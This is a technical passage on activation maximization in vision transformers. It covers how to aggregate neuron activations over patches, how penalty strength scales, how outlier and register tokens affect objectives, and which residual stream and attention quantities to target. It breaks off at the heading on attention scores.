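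Researchers also still study feedforward neurons without optimizing images. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) ranks images of simple shapes by how strongly they activate each MLP neuron in CLIP's vision encoder, and looks for neurons whose top images share a feature. It justifies the choice of layer partly by noting that MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters. In ViT-B/16 they hold about two thirds. That is a good reason to study the layer, but not to expect a single neuron in it to have a legible image.

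## Combining a target's activations over image positions

A feedforward neuron in ViT-B/16 has a separate value at each of 196 patches, but gradient ascent maximizes a single number, so the values have to be combined. Ghiasi and colleagues sum them and don't report trying other methods. Other methods are just as easy to code and can produce quite different images for the same neuron.

### Aggregation rules and their gradients

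Write $a_p$ for the target's value at patch $p$ and $N$ for the number of patches. Under any rule, the gradient of the objective is a weighted sum of the gradients at the individual patches:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = \sum_p \omega_p\, \frac{\partial a_p}{\partial x}, \qquad \omega_p = \frac{\partial J}{\partial a_p}$$

The rules differ only in the weights $\omega_p$.

| Rule | $J$ | Weight $\omega_p$ |
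|---|---|---|
| One token $q$ | $a_q$ | 1 at $q$, 0 elsewhere |
| Sum | $\sum_p a_p$ | 1 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_p a_p$ | $1/N$ |
| Maximum | $\max_p a_p$ | 1 at the highest patch, 0 elsewhere |
| Log-sum-exp | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_p e^{\beta a_p}$ | $e^{\beta a_p} / \sum_r e^{\beta a_r}$ |
| Sum of squares | $\sum_p a_p^2$ | $2a_p$ |
| Weighted sum | $\sum_p m_p a_p$ | $m_p$ |

A mask is a weighted sum in which every $m_p$ is 0 or 1. Log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. As $\beta$ grows, nearly all the weight goes to the highest patch, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the weights even out to $1/N$, as in the mean. Log-sum-exp's advantage over the maximum is that weight moves gradually between patches instead of jumping.

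The sum of squares also rewards negative values. A residual stream coordinate can be strongly negative, so the search pushes its value at each patch towards whichever sign it starts with, and the image can mix patterns that raise the coordinate with patterns that lower it. A neuron's activation after GELU never falls below about −0.17, which prevents this mixing, but a patch where the neuron is inactive can get stuck. The squared activation has a small peak of 0.03 where the input to GELU is about −0.75, and gradient ascent from any negative input leads to that peak.

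### Why sums favour repeated texture

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 at all 196 patches of image A, but in image B it has an activation of 5 at one patch and 0 at the others.

| Rule | Image A | Image B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, at B's active patch | 1 | 5 | B |
| One token, at any other patch | 1 | 0 | A |
| Sum | 196 | 5 | A |
| Mean | 1 | 0.026 | A |
| Maximum | 1 | 5 | B |
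| Log-sum-exp, $\beta = 1$ | 6.28 | 5.84 | A |
| Log-sum-exp, $\beta = 2$ | 3.64 | 5.00 | B |
| Sum of squares | 196 | 25 | A |

Under the sum, B would need an activation above 196 at its one patch to overtake A. Squaring the activations before summing still leaves A ahead, and B moves ahead only at the fourth power. Log-sum-exp ranks B above A only when $\beta$ exceeds about 1.23, so a "smooth maximum" with a low $\beta$ behaves much like a mean. This threshold depends on the scale of the activations, so a $\beta$ that works for one neuron may be too low for another.

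Layer normalization comes just before the feedforward layer and gives every token's vector the same length, √768 or about 27.7, before the learned scale and offset. A neuron's value at one patch therefore has a ceiling that depends only on the weights. Once a patch is close to that ceiling, the search can only raise the sum much further by activating the neuron at other patches. The feedforward layer uses the same weights at every token, so a pattern that activates the neuron at one patch will usually activate it at others, and the simplest way to raise the sum is to repeat that pattern.

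This does no harm for a neuron that responds to gravel, since gravel does cover large parts of photographs. It is more misleading for a neuron that responds to something small. Maximizing a neuron that detects eyes may produce an image full of eyes, although the neuron is active at only a couple of patches in a photograph. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied about 6,600 features of vision transformers. They obtained these features with sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite a layer's activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions. Features in early layers often responded at only a few patches of a photograph, and sometimes at just one. They therefore display the most active patches instead of the most active whole images.

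The rule for combining activations also affects how photographs are ranked. A photograph with an activation of 0.1 at each of 196 patches has a sum of 19.6, so summing ranks it above one with an activation of 5 at only one patch. For a feature that responds at very few patches, the maximum is better for choosing photographs to show beside the optimized image.

Using the maximum as the objective would normally give one clear copy of the pattern. It also helps with silent neurons, which give a post-GELU objective almost no useful gradient. Suppose that on a noise image the inputs to GELU at the 196 patches vary independently, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. Most patches then have a gradient in the wrong direction, but the highest input will typically be near +0.7, where the gradient is strong and in the right direction. The disadvantage is that the initial noise determines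 where the pattern forms, and early in the run the highest patch can change from step to step, so the search may start several patterns and finish only one. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the maximum and the sum for vision transformers. Another way to avoid repetition is to match the activations of real photographs, as *VITAL* does.

### Sum, mean and the strength of the penalty

The mean is the sum divided by 196, so without a penalty both have the same best image. With a fixed penalty they don't, because

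$$\frac{1}{196}\sum_p a_p - \lambda R = \frac{1}{196}\Big(\sum_p a_p - 196\,\lambda R\Big)$$

Switching from the sum to the mean without changing $\lambda$ makes the penalty 196 times stronger relative to the target. In Ghiasi and colleagues' recipe, a neuron with a value of 1 at every patch would then contribute 1, and the smoothing penalty of about 17 for noise would outweigh it. To get the same images with the mean, $\lambda$ has to fall from 0.00005 to about 0.00000026.

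Zhu and Cangelosi write only that they "aggregate" values across tokens, which could mean summing or averaging. Their published algorithm has no penalty, so averaging would follow the same path as summing if the step size were 196 times larger.

A single token and the maximum are also on the scale of one patch, but neither needs the same correction. The weight at the chosen patch is 1, as under the sum, and total variation is a local penalty, so the balance between target and penalty at that patch hardly changes. Elsewhere the target gives little or no gradient, and the penalty smooths the image. Log-sum-exp is harder to tune because its weights always add up to 1. Each patch has a weight of 1/196 while the activations are even, but once one patch's activation is clearly the largest, its weight approaches 1. The same $\lambda$ can therefore be far too strong at the start of a run and about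 right at the end.

Even with the sum, the balance between activation and penalty changes across models. ViT-B/32 divides a 224 by 224 image into 49 patches instead of 196, so for the same activation per patch the sum is a quarter as large, while the total variation of a given image stays the same. Ghiasi and colleagues list one value of $\lambda$ for both models. A larger image with the same patch size doesn't cause this problem, because the number of patches and the total variation grow together.

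### Targets at a single position

Ottlik's slides on DeiT-S/16 give the most detailed results for feedforward neurons at one position, all from the first block. When the target is a neuron at one patch, the optimized image has a small "ball" at that patch and a more general texture everywhere else. The ball can be a solid colour or have its own texture. Ottlik shows the images for neuron 0 at a series of patches, and the ball moves with the target patch.

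The rest of the image changes less from patch to patch than the ball does. Only some neurons have much the same pattern at every position. Ottlik also optimized each neuron over all patches at once. The result was often, but not always, a good summary of the single-patch images.

For these observations, Ottlik looked at only the first 30 neurons at the first 23 positions, which are the class token and 22 patches from the top two rows. A pattern near the edge of the image has less room around it, so positions in the middle might have given more consistent results. It's also unclear from the slides whether Ottlik repeated the optimization at the same patch with different starting noise. Without such repeats, a difference between two positions could just come from the optimization reaching different local maxima.

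The texture around the ball may contribute to the activation, since attention lets every patch affect the target even in the first block. It may also be a side effect of how Ottlik optimized the image. He used a Fourier basis, where each component covers the whole image, so a change that improves the ball also changes pixels far away. Ottlik's colour test suggests that neuron 0 responds less to its brownish yellow background than to blue, but a more direct check would be to replace everything outside the ball with grey and measure how much of the activation remains.

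Ottlik describes only general textures and neon patterns in the images for the class token, and mentions no ball. This makes sense because in the first block the class token can receive image information only through attention, as a weighted sum over all patches.

Benjamin Badger's *Transformer and Mixer Features* reports a similar concentration in the larger ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16. When the target is one output of a block's MLP at one patch, the optimized image generally concentrates on the region that patch covers. Badger compares this with MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a feedforward layer applied across the patches. In MLP-Mixer, a target at one patch usually produces a pattern over the whole image, or in some part of it unrelated to the patch. By block 4, the target's patch can't be identified from some of the images. When the objective covers all patches, the images from the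 two architectures look more alike.

Badger also tried to reconstruct a photograph from the activations of its first 28 patches, roughly the top two rows. This worked to some extent for MLP-Mixer but not for the ViT. Measuring the match by the angle between activation vectors, instead of the difference between their values, spread information beyond those rows in the ViT, but the reconstructions were poor. So part of the apparent locality may depend on the objective. Still, the MLP-Mixer result shows that the optimization procedure doesn't always produce a pattern at the chosen patch.

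Patch activation maps on photographs are consistent with this. Ghiasi and colleagues found that neurons in deep layers still respond mainly where the relevant content is, except in the last block, where the tokens mix so thoroughly that the choice of position matters little.

### Position embeddings and jitter

Part of each patch token's position embedding reaches the neuron. If $c(x)$ is the part of the neuron's input that comes from the image and $e_p$ is the embedding of patch $p$, then in an early layer, approximately,

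$$t_p \approx c(x) + w \cdot e_p$$

where $w$ combines the neuron's weights with the scaling from layer normalization. In a sum taken before GELU, the second term is just a constant and has almost no effect on the search. After GELU it matters, because it helps to decide which patches are silent. If $w \cdot e_p$ is about −3 in the lower half of the image and 0 in the upper half, the texture may form only in the upper half.

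An image optimized over all patches can therefore show that a neuron depends on position. Ottlik's slides include images whose bottom right differs from their top left, and Ottlik suggests that attention may be mixing in more global information there. Position embeddings could produce the same effect. Kim and colleagues report that vision transformers have specialized features for spatial position. An image optimized at a single position could be quite misleading for such a feature, because almost any content might activate the feature if it responds to that position, and the search might find nothing if it doesn't.

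Heavy jitter works when the target is a sum over positions, but not when it is at a fixed patch. Ghiasi and colleagues' jitter allows 65 shifts per axis, and a given pixel near the target falls inside its 16-pixel-wide patch for only 16 of them, or about 6 percent of the time when both axes vary. This spreads the gradient over a region 80 pixels wide, with 25 times the area of the patch. The content then has to work at any offset, so the search will tend to produce a broad blob of texture instead of one well-placed shape.

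Limiting the shifts to a few pixels avoids most of this. Another option is to move the target with the image, so that when the image shifts right by 16 pixels, the objective uses the next token to the right. That keeps the pattern on the target but averages over several position embeddings, so it doesn't suit a study of one position. Taking the maximum over positions does the same automatically, since the pattern can produce the highest activation at any position.

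### Tokens without a patch

The class token has no pixels of its own, which is a good reason to leave it out of any sum over image positions. Zhu and Cangelosi's expression, `hidden_states[layer][:, :, idx]`, takes every token in the sequence. In the usual implementations that includes the class token, although they don't mention this.

Printing the target's value at each position will show whether the class token supplies much of the sum. The slice `[:, 1:, idx]` leaves it out. Some DeiT models have a second extra token for distillation (learning from a teacher model), and some recent models have several more called registers, so the slice should start after all of them. Anyone studying the class token itself can target it alone instead of summing it with the 196 patches.

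### Windowed models

Swin has no class token to make a decision about, but it also handles position differently. The standard version starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels and restricts attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches. Every second block shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders.

In Swin's first block, a target at one position can depend only on its own window of 28 by 28 pixels. After the second block, the region is at most 56 by 56 pixels. Pixels outside the region get zero gradient from the target, so any texture there must come from the prior or the parametrization. An early Swin neuron is therefore more like a neuron in a convolutional network than one in a ViT. Swin also replaces the position embedding with a learned bias for the relative position of two patches in a window, so a patch's position in its window can matter more than its position in the image.

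The number of tokens changes with depth too. Swin merges each 2 by 2 group of patches between stages, so on a 224 by 224 image its four stages have 3,136, 784, 196 and 49 tokens. With a summed objective and a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty is 64 times stronger relative to the objective in the last stage than in the first. If you use the same settings for every stage, you could easily mistake this effect for a change in the features. Using the mean, with $\lambda$ chosen to suit it, avoids this. The mean also matches how images are classified in Swin, which averages the final tokens instead of reading a class token.

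### Outlier tokens

A sum gives every patch the same weight, but patches can still contribute unequally. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that large vision transformers give a few patch tokens a much larger norm (vector length) than the rest. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, most tokens leave the network with a norm below 100, but about 2.37 percent have a norm above 150. These *outlier tokens* typically have around ten times the norm of the others and start to stand out around layer 15 of 40.

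Outlier tokens appear mostly where a patch looks like its neighbours, for example in a plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on individual tokens to find out what information they held. The models predicted a token's position correctly 41.7 percent of the time from ordinary tokens but only 22.8 percent from outliers, and they also reconstructed a patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. Outliers were much better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a randomly chosen outlier token gave 79.1 percent accuracy, compared with 17.1 percent for an ordinary token. They concluded that the model reuses tokens with little local information to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with extra *register* tokens that belong to no patch, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens.

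Darcet and colleagues saw outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) also found them in smaller models, including DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, but not in DINOv2-S. Neither study covers the original ViT-B/16 that Ghiasi and colleagues used for most of their pictures, so it is unclear whether outliers affect those pictures.

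Swin's high-norm tokens, by contrast, cluster on meaningful regions of the image, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found them slightly better than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels. Removing them from an objective could remove the content that the target responds to.

### The neurons that produce outliers

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to individual feedforward neurons, which they call *register neurons*. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, outliers appear just after layer 6's feedforward layer. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer are consistently very active at the strongest outlier, and the activation maps of the three they display match the positions of all the outliers almost perfectly. DINOv2-L has a similar small group in layer 17.

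To test whether these neurons cause the outliers, Jiang and colleagues copied each one's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch. Random neurons didn't have this effect, even when given the register neurons' high activations, so the size of the activation isn't enough by itself. They also moved the outliers into an extra token outside the image, without retraining. Zeroing the register neurons cut OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 percent, so the model depends on the outliers.

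A register neuron is an awkward target for activation maximization. Jiang and colleagues argue that its role is unrelated to any particular image feature. Gradient ascent will still produce an image, perhaps a flat or repetitive one, since outliers tend to appear at redundant patches. A viewer might then call the neuron a blank-sky detector, which could accurately describe what activates it without explaining what it does.

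### Could a few tokens dominate the sum?

A few outlier tokens could dominate the sum when the target is a coordinate of the residual stream. DINOv2's largest model divides a 224 by 224 image into 256 patches, so an outlier rate of 2.37 percent means about six outliers. If their values were ten times larger in every coordinate, those six tokens would supply 19 percent of a typical sum. But their large values are concentrated in a few coordinates, where their share can be higher. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports extreme values at a few tokens in CLIP and DINOv2, in patches that vary from image to image. Jiang and colleagues found that register neurons in OpenCLIP write especially strongly to certain coordinates, such as 408 and 579.

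Suppose an outlier has a value of 100 in one such coordinate. An ordinary token with a norm of 50, spread evenly over 1,536 coordinates, has a value of about 1.3 in each. Six outliers then contribute 600, and the other 250 patches contribute at most about 320. Maximizing that coordinate would mostly produce more or stronger outliers, whatever the coordinate encodes at ordinary patches.

Most feedforward neurons should be less exposed, because layer normalization removes the difference in length before the token reaches the neuron. It also shrinks the rest of an outlier token. If the norm is ten times the usual size, the image-dependent part of the neuron's input falls to about a tenth, and so does its gradient. The outlier would then act as a nearly constant term that hardly affects the search. The exceptions are register neurons and neurons with large positive weights on the extreme coordinates,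 for which each new outlier adds a large amount to the sum.

This reasoning comes from the architecture, and no published work seems to have tested it. The work on registers doesn't use activation maximization, and the papers on activation maximization don't measure token norms, so the number of outliers in an optimized image is unknown. The repeated textures that sums favour might encourage outliers, since patches in such an image often resemble their neighbours. However, Ghiasi and colleagues obtained their legible image of skulls and tombstones from layer 10 of a CLIP model, a family in which outliers are common, so outliers may not interfere much with visualizing an ordinary feedforward neuron.

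*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) reports that features learned from outlier tokens mostly concern background and texture. This does not establish that a sum dominated by outliers must give textures, because the tokens studied may not be real outliers. The paper labelled the top 2.37 percent of tokens by norm as outliers in DINOv2-small, a model in which neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found real outliers. The labelled tokens may just be ordinary ones at the upper end of the range.

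Until someone runs the experiment, a simple safeguard is to record each token's contribution to $J$ at the end of a run. If a few tokens supply most of it, the next step is to repeat the run with those tokens masked, recomputing the mask from the token norms at every optimization step because outliers can move as the image changes. Another check is to add Jiang and colleagues' extra token to an existing model, which moves the outliers out of the image patches so that the objective can sum over the patches alone.

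## Patch-token coordinates as targets

Activation maximization can target any of the 768 numbers in a ViT-B/16 patch token instead of a feedforward neuron. Ghiasi and colleagues tried this and published the resulting images as failures, while three other projects have published patterned images from what appear to be the same numbers. The disagreement is easier to judge once we know which numbers each project maximized, because "coordinate 300 in block 6" can mean several things.

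### The stream, the update and the whole token

Suppose coordinate 300 of a patch token is 2.0 after block 5. Block 6's attention layer adds 0.3 and its feedforward layer then subtracts 0.5, leaving 1.8. The 1.8 is a coordinate of the residual stream, and the −0.5 is the same coordinate of the feedforward layer's output before the model adds it to the stream. Maximizing the stream coordinate rewards contributions from the embedding or any of the first six blocks, while maximizing the output coordinate rewards only the contribution from block 6's feedforward layer.

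In PyTorch's ViT code, `encoder.layers[5]` returns the stream after block 6, and `encoder.layers[5].mlp` returns the feedforward output alone. The two tensors have the same shape, so using the wrong one produces no error.

A target can also combine all 768 coordinates of a token. *Transformer and Mixer Features* includes images that maximize every element of one patch's vector at once, which amounts to maximizing their sum. The target can also be the vector's length. Both are odd choices in a network with layer normalization. Benjamin Badger's companion page, *Representation in Vision Transformers and Attentionless Models*, shows that layer normalization gives the same output for the vectors (0, 2, 4), (−1, 0, 1) and (2.1, 2.2, 2.3). The sum is 768 times the mean, so maximizing it raises the mean, which the next layer normalization removes. Length has at least an indirect effect, because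 later additions change the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

For a ViT, Badger's whole-vector images mostly show a bright yellow square over the chosen patch. This is plausible for a sum over hundreds of coordinates, whose individual patterns would largely average out.

Matching a whole activation vector to a reference is more informative than maximizing a single coordinate. Fel and colleagues recorded the activations that a photograph produces in a ViT's penultimate layer, then searched for an image that produces similar ones. The resulting image shows what information about the photograph the layer keeps, rather than what activates a given coordinate.

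### Where a coordinate starts

Before block 1, coordinate $i$ of a patch token is the dot product of the patch's pixels with one learned filter (column $i$ of $E$), plus a constant from the position embedding. If pixel values must lie between −1 and 1, this starting value can be maximized in every patch without a search, by setting each pixel to the sign of its filter weight and repeating the same tile across the image.

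How that tile looks depends on the filter. Badger plotted a sample of ViT-B/32's filters after training. Some were wavelets, which are stripes that fade out towards the edges, but around half had no discernible pattern. For coordinates with patternless filters, noise is the correct result at depth zero. An image prior could hide the noise, but only by moving the image away from the optimum.

Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, give a more optimistic account of the filters. They multiplied patches of photographs by a filter, pixel by pixel, and displayed the products. They report that filter 714 of their ViT brings out elephants and fish, and filter 732 brings out dogs and cats. But each product contains the photograph itself, so an object with strong edges can show up whatever the filter responds to. Each filter also covers a patch only 16 pixels wide,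 so it can't respond to the shape of a whole elephant.

Heavy jitter removes most of the filter's pattern from an optimized image. Write $f_u$ for the filter weight at pixel $u$ of a patch, in one colour channel, and $c_p$ for the corner of patch $p$. Adding up the target over all patches and over all 256 shifts $s$ within a patch, with the image wrapping around at the edges, gives

$$\sum_s \sum_p \sum_u f_u\, x(c_p + u + s) = \Big(\sum_u f_u\Big)\Big(\sum_y x(y)\Big)$$

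where $y$ runs over every pixel in the image. The right-hand side depends only on the image's average colour. Stripes that match the filter at one shift oppose it at another, and because the coordinate can be negative, the two cancel. (They wouldn't cancel after GELU, which nearly removes the negative values.)

Ghiasi and colleagues shift the image by up to 32 pixels, which covers all the positions within a 16-pixel patch almost equally. With these shifts, the patch filter can contribute little more than a tint to the image for a stream coordinate, so any texture has to come from what the blocks add.

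### Why the same index looks alike at different depths

Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that images for the same coordinate in different layers can resemble each other, and they attribute this to the skip connections. The reasoning takes only a few lines. Let $J_l$ be coordinate $i$ of the stream after block $l$, summed over patches, and let $D_m$ be the total that block $m$ adds to it. For any earlier block $k$,

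$$J_l = J_k + \sum_{m=k+1}^{l} D_m, \qquad \nabla J_l = \nabla J_k + \sum_{m=k+1}^{l} \nabla D_m$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient for block $k$ is still there, at full strength, in the gradient for block $l$. If the part added in between is perpendicular to it and $r$ times as long, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is

$$\cos(\nabla J_k, \nabla J_l) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

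For $r = 0.5$ this is 0.89, and for $r = 3$ it is 0.32. In a rough model where the embedding and every block contribute perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine is 0.93 between blocks 5 and 6 but 0.39 between blocks 1 and 12. Neighbouring blocks should therefore give similar images, and the resemblance should fade as the blocks get further apart. Real blocks may depart from this model. For instance, a block's output can oppose the value already in the stream, which would weaken the resemblance.

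Nothing similar links the outputs of two layers before the model adds them to the stream, so comparing those outputs would test the explanation. If coordinate 300 of the feedforward output still gives similar images in blocks 5 and 6, the skip connections can't be the only cause. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Nguyen and colleagues' pictures of deeper layers also can't show whether a coordinate keeps responding to the same thing from layer to layer, because their method assumes it does. To draw coordinate $j$ after a block, they combine the filter products for coordinate $j$ across patches, using the attention weights averaged over heads. This leaves out the value matrices and the feedforward layers, which are the parts that could change what a coordinate responds to.

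Carry-over also means that similar images from successive blocks may not be separate findings. If coordinate 300 gives a clear picture of fur in blocks 4, 5 and 6, blocks 5 and 6 might have added almost nothing to that coordinate. Targeting only what each block adds would separate their contributions.

### The published images

Ghiasi and colleagues show their failed visualizations in an appendix, each beside the ImageNet validation photograph that most activates the same target. They describe the targets as "the input of the attention layers", which makes them coordinates of the residual stream. The optimized images are roughly meaningful in early layers and hard to interpret in deep ones. Ghiasi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that deeper layers have to fit more than 768 features into 768 coordinates, which is known as superposition.

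They don't specify whether they measured the stream before or after layer normalization. Without normalization, the stream tends to grow as blocks add to it. Under the rough model above, the gradient of a stream coordinate would be about 2.5 times as long after block 12 as after block 1. The same smoothing penalty would then be correspondingly weaker relative to the target, so images for deeper blocks could be noisier even if their coordinates were no more entangled.

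Normalization removes this growth. The search also has to raise the coordinate relative to the other 767, because lengthening the whole vector no longer helps. Before the learned scale and offset are applied, a normalized coordinate can't exceed $\sqrt{767}$, or about 27.7.

Zhu and Cangelosi take their channels from a tensor called `hidden_states`. Hugging Face's Transformers library uses that name for the embedding output and the output of each block, so their target is almost certainly the residual stream of ViT-B/16 before normalization. Their images come only from layers 1 to 5. Layers 1 and 2 gave fine textures such as dots, lines and stripes, which Zhu and Cangelosi compare to fabric. Layers 3 and 4 gave more structured groupings, and layer 5 gave complex patterns organized across the whole image.

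It is unclear whether these images are legible, because Zhu and Cangelosi describe no photographs that strongly activate the same channels. They concede that a ViT's early representations are often harder for humans to interpret than those of convolutional networks.

Some of the regularity may also come from the patch grid. In a separate experiment, Zhu and Cangelosi made small changes to photographs that led a network to misclassify them. The changes formed a grid or checkerboard for ViT-B/16 but had much less structure for the convolutional ResNet50V2. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the ViT's patch-based input may be responsible. The dots and stripes in layers 1 and 2 could partly be repeated patch filters, depending on how far the random shifts moved the image, which they don't specify.

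Badger's code on the companion page runs `x = self.model.encoder.layers[i](x)` for each block in turn and returns `x`, the residual stream. If the feature images in *Transformer and Mixer Features* were made with the same code, their targets are residual stream coordinates too.

PyTorch adds the position embedding in the encoder's forward step, just before the blocks. Badger's loop calls the blocks directly, so as printed it never adds the embedding. This would also explain why giving an untrained ViT the position embeddings of a trained one made no noticeable difference to how well its first block represented an image in Badger's results. Badger's feature images may therefore come from a slightly different network from the one that PyTorch distributes.

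Fel and colleagues used MACO on "specific channels" in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT. They also show channels from several blocks of a ViT. Neither the main text nor the appendix identifies the tensor these channels come from, so a channel could be a coordinate of the residual stream, a coordinate of a layer's output or a feedforward neuron. The official PyTorch implementation, serre-lab's *Horama*, doesn't resolve this because users supply their own objective, and the example in its documentation is a class score of a ResNet.

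| Source | Probable tensor | Depth shown | Image prior | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasi and colleagues | Stream, perhaps normalized | Early and deep layers | Jitter, colour shift, noise, total variation | Roughly meaningful early, entangled deep |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | Stream | Layers 1 to 5 | Fourier form, random transformations | Dots and stripes, then complex patterns |
| *Transformer and Mixer Features* | Stream, perhaps without position embeddings | Early and deep layers | Blur, jitter | Repeated patterns, then more abstract ones |
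| Fel and colleagues | Unknown | Blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 | Natural spectrum, crops, noise | Patterned, without scores |

### What explains the disagreement

The results of Ghiasi and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Zhu and Cangelosi mostly because the two studies show results from different depths. Both found some structure in early layers, but Zhu and Cangelosi show no results from the layers where Ghiasi and colleagues did worst, so their study adds to the evidence for early coordinates without contradicting those failures. Zhu and Cangelosi also say that human-understandable images are harder to generate in deeper layers and that gradients tend to be less informative in large ViTs.

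The choice of tensor probably explains little, since three of the four projects seem to have used the residual stream. The channels in the fourth, by Fel and colleagues, may have been feedforward neurons, in which case its images would not be evidence about stream coordinates.

For the remaining images, the deeper ones from Fel and colleagues and from Badger, the prior and the selection of examples both matter. MACO gives every image a natural spectrum, so a pattern in block 10 is weaker evidence than it would be under total variation. Fel and colleagues' measurements don't resolve this, because both their metrics and their test with human participants cover only images optimized for class scores. Running MACO on random combinations of coordinates in the same block would show how much of the pattern comes from the prior.

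Ghiasi and colleagues chose examples of failure, while the other three projects display images to illustrate what their methods can do. None of them reports what proportion of coordinates gave a legible image. Each block has 768 coordinates, so one project could find ten good images and another ten bad ones in the same layer.

The number of optimization steps could matter too. Badger tried to reconstruct photographs from the outputs of different blocks in a ViT-B/32 with a trained patch embedding but untrained blocks. With 1,500 steps, the reconstructions got worse with depth. With 105,000 steps, the last block gave a better reconstruction than the first block had with 1,500. Matching a whole layer is a different task from maximizing one coordinate, and untrained blocks may behave differently from trained ones. Still, the result shows that images from deep layers can be poor because the optimization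 stopped too early. Ghiasi and colleagues used 400 steps at every depth.

The evidence supports using early stream coordinates to look for simple textures. It doesn't show that deep coordinates regularly give legible images, or that they can't. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* avoids the problem of single coordinates by extracting learned directions from the same stream.

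### Coordinates with extreme values

A few coordinates behave so differently from the rest that their images need a separate explanation. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun and colleagues called a value massive if its magnitude was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. In the language models they studied, setting these values to zero ruined performance, but replacing them with their averages had almost no effect. They concluded that these values act like constant bias terms and carry little information about the input.

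Some vision transformers have such values too. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the most likely candidates are coordinates such as 408 and 579, which Jiang and colleagues' register neurons write to especially strongly.

No published study seems to have used activation maximization on one of these coordinates, but the architecture suggests what would happen. The feedforward layer's contribution to coordinate $i$ at a patch is $\sum_n (W_2)_{in} h_n$, plus a constant. If a register neuron has a large positive weight to that coordinate, the easiest way to raise the sum is to activate the neuron at as many patches as possible. The image would then show what triggers register neurons. If the weight is large and negative, the search would avoid activating the neuron and so avoid creating outliers.

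Two coordinates with large weights of the same sign from the same register neurons should therefore give similar images, even though their indices are unrelated. This similarity is easy to distinguish from the effect of skip connections, which make the same index give similar images at different depths.

An extreme coordinate may also break that carry-over at one block. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, that would be block 6, where the outliers first appear. If its feedforward layer adds a gradient perpendicular to the earlier one and ten times as long, the cosine between the gradients before and after the layer is only about 0.1. Coordinate 408 might then give an ordinary texture up to that layer, a quite different image just after it, and little change from then on.

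Normalizing the stream before measuring the target reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a coordinate is 100 at six outlier patches and 1 at the other 190, the outliers supply 76 percent of the sum. After normalization, each outlier can contribute at most 27.7, so if the ordinary patches stay at about 1, the outliers' share falls to 47 percent or less.

A researcher can find extreme coordinates before optimizing by running a few hundred photographs through the model and comparing each coordinate's largest magnitude with its median. A maximum hundreds of times the median is a clear warning. If only two of the 768 coordinates are extreme, a random sample of 30 has about an 8 percent chance of including at least one of them. That is too rare to explain why Ghiasi and colleagues got such poor images from deep coordinates in general.

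## Attention queries, keys, scores and head outputs as targets

Ghiasi and colleagues got noise when they maximized queries, keys and values. An attention head has other quantities to maximize, but some have been tried only a few times, informally, and head outputs seem not to have been tried at all.

### The objectives

For head $h$ in a given block, the choices are:

| Target | Objective |
|---|---|
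| Coordinate $i$ of the query | $\sum_p q^h_{p,i}$ |
| Coordinate $i$ of the key | $\sum_p k^h_{p,i}$ |
| Coordinate $i$ of the value | $\sum_p v^h_{p,i}$ |
| Score between query token $p$ and key token $r$ | $q^h_p \cdot k^h_r / 8$ |
| Coordinate $i$ of the head output | $\sum_p \sum_r A^h_{pr}\, v^h_{r,i}$ |
| Head output along a direction $d$ | $\sum_p (o^h_p W^h_O) \cdot d$ |

The 8 is the square root of the head's 64 dimensions. $W^h_O$ is the 64-by-768 part of the block's projection matrix that belongs to head $h$, and $d$ is any direction in the residual stream.

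Each coordinate of a query, key or value is a fixed weighted sum of the 768 normalized residual stream coordinates. Many implementations store the queries of all 12 heads side by side in one vector of 768 numbers. Index 300 of that vector is coordinate 44 of head 4, counting from zero, and does not correspond to coordinate 300 of the residual stream.

### Queries, keys and values

Ghiasi and colleagues applied their usual method to queries, keys and values in early and deep layers. High-frequency, adversarial-looking patterns dominated the images, and the early-layer images looked no different from the deep-layer ones. The method failed more completely here than it had on stream coordinates, which gave roughly meaningful images in early layers. They write that the difficulty is "more extreme in deeper layers", which fits their stream images better than their query, key and value images.

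The recipe may partly cause the early failures. In block 1, a query coordinate is a linear filter on the pixels of one patch, apart from layer normalization and a constant from the position embedding. As with stream coordinates, the recipe's heavy jitter nearly cancels such a filter. The filter can be computed without a search by multiplying the patch embedding $E$ by the relevant column of $W^h_Q$, after including the normalization's learned scale. Clear stripes in the computed filter would show that the recipe had hidden them.

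These vectors can be informative despite the noise. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) note that image segmentation researchers got their best results using key vectors as features. Those researchers used the whole vector, whereas activation maximization targets one coordinate, and the coordinates are arbitrary because the basis of the queries and keys can change without changing any score.

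### Scores between two tokens

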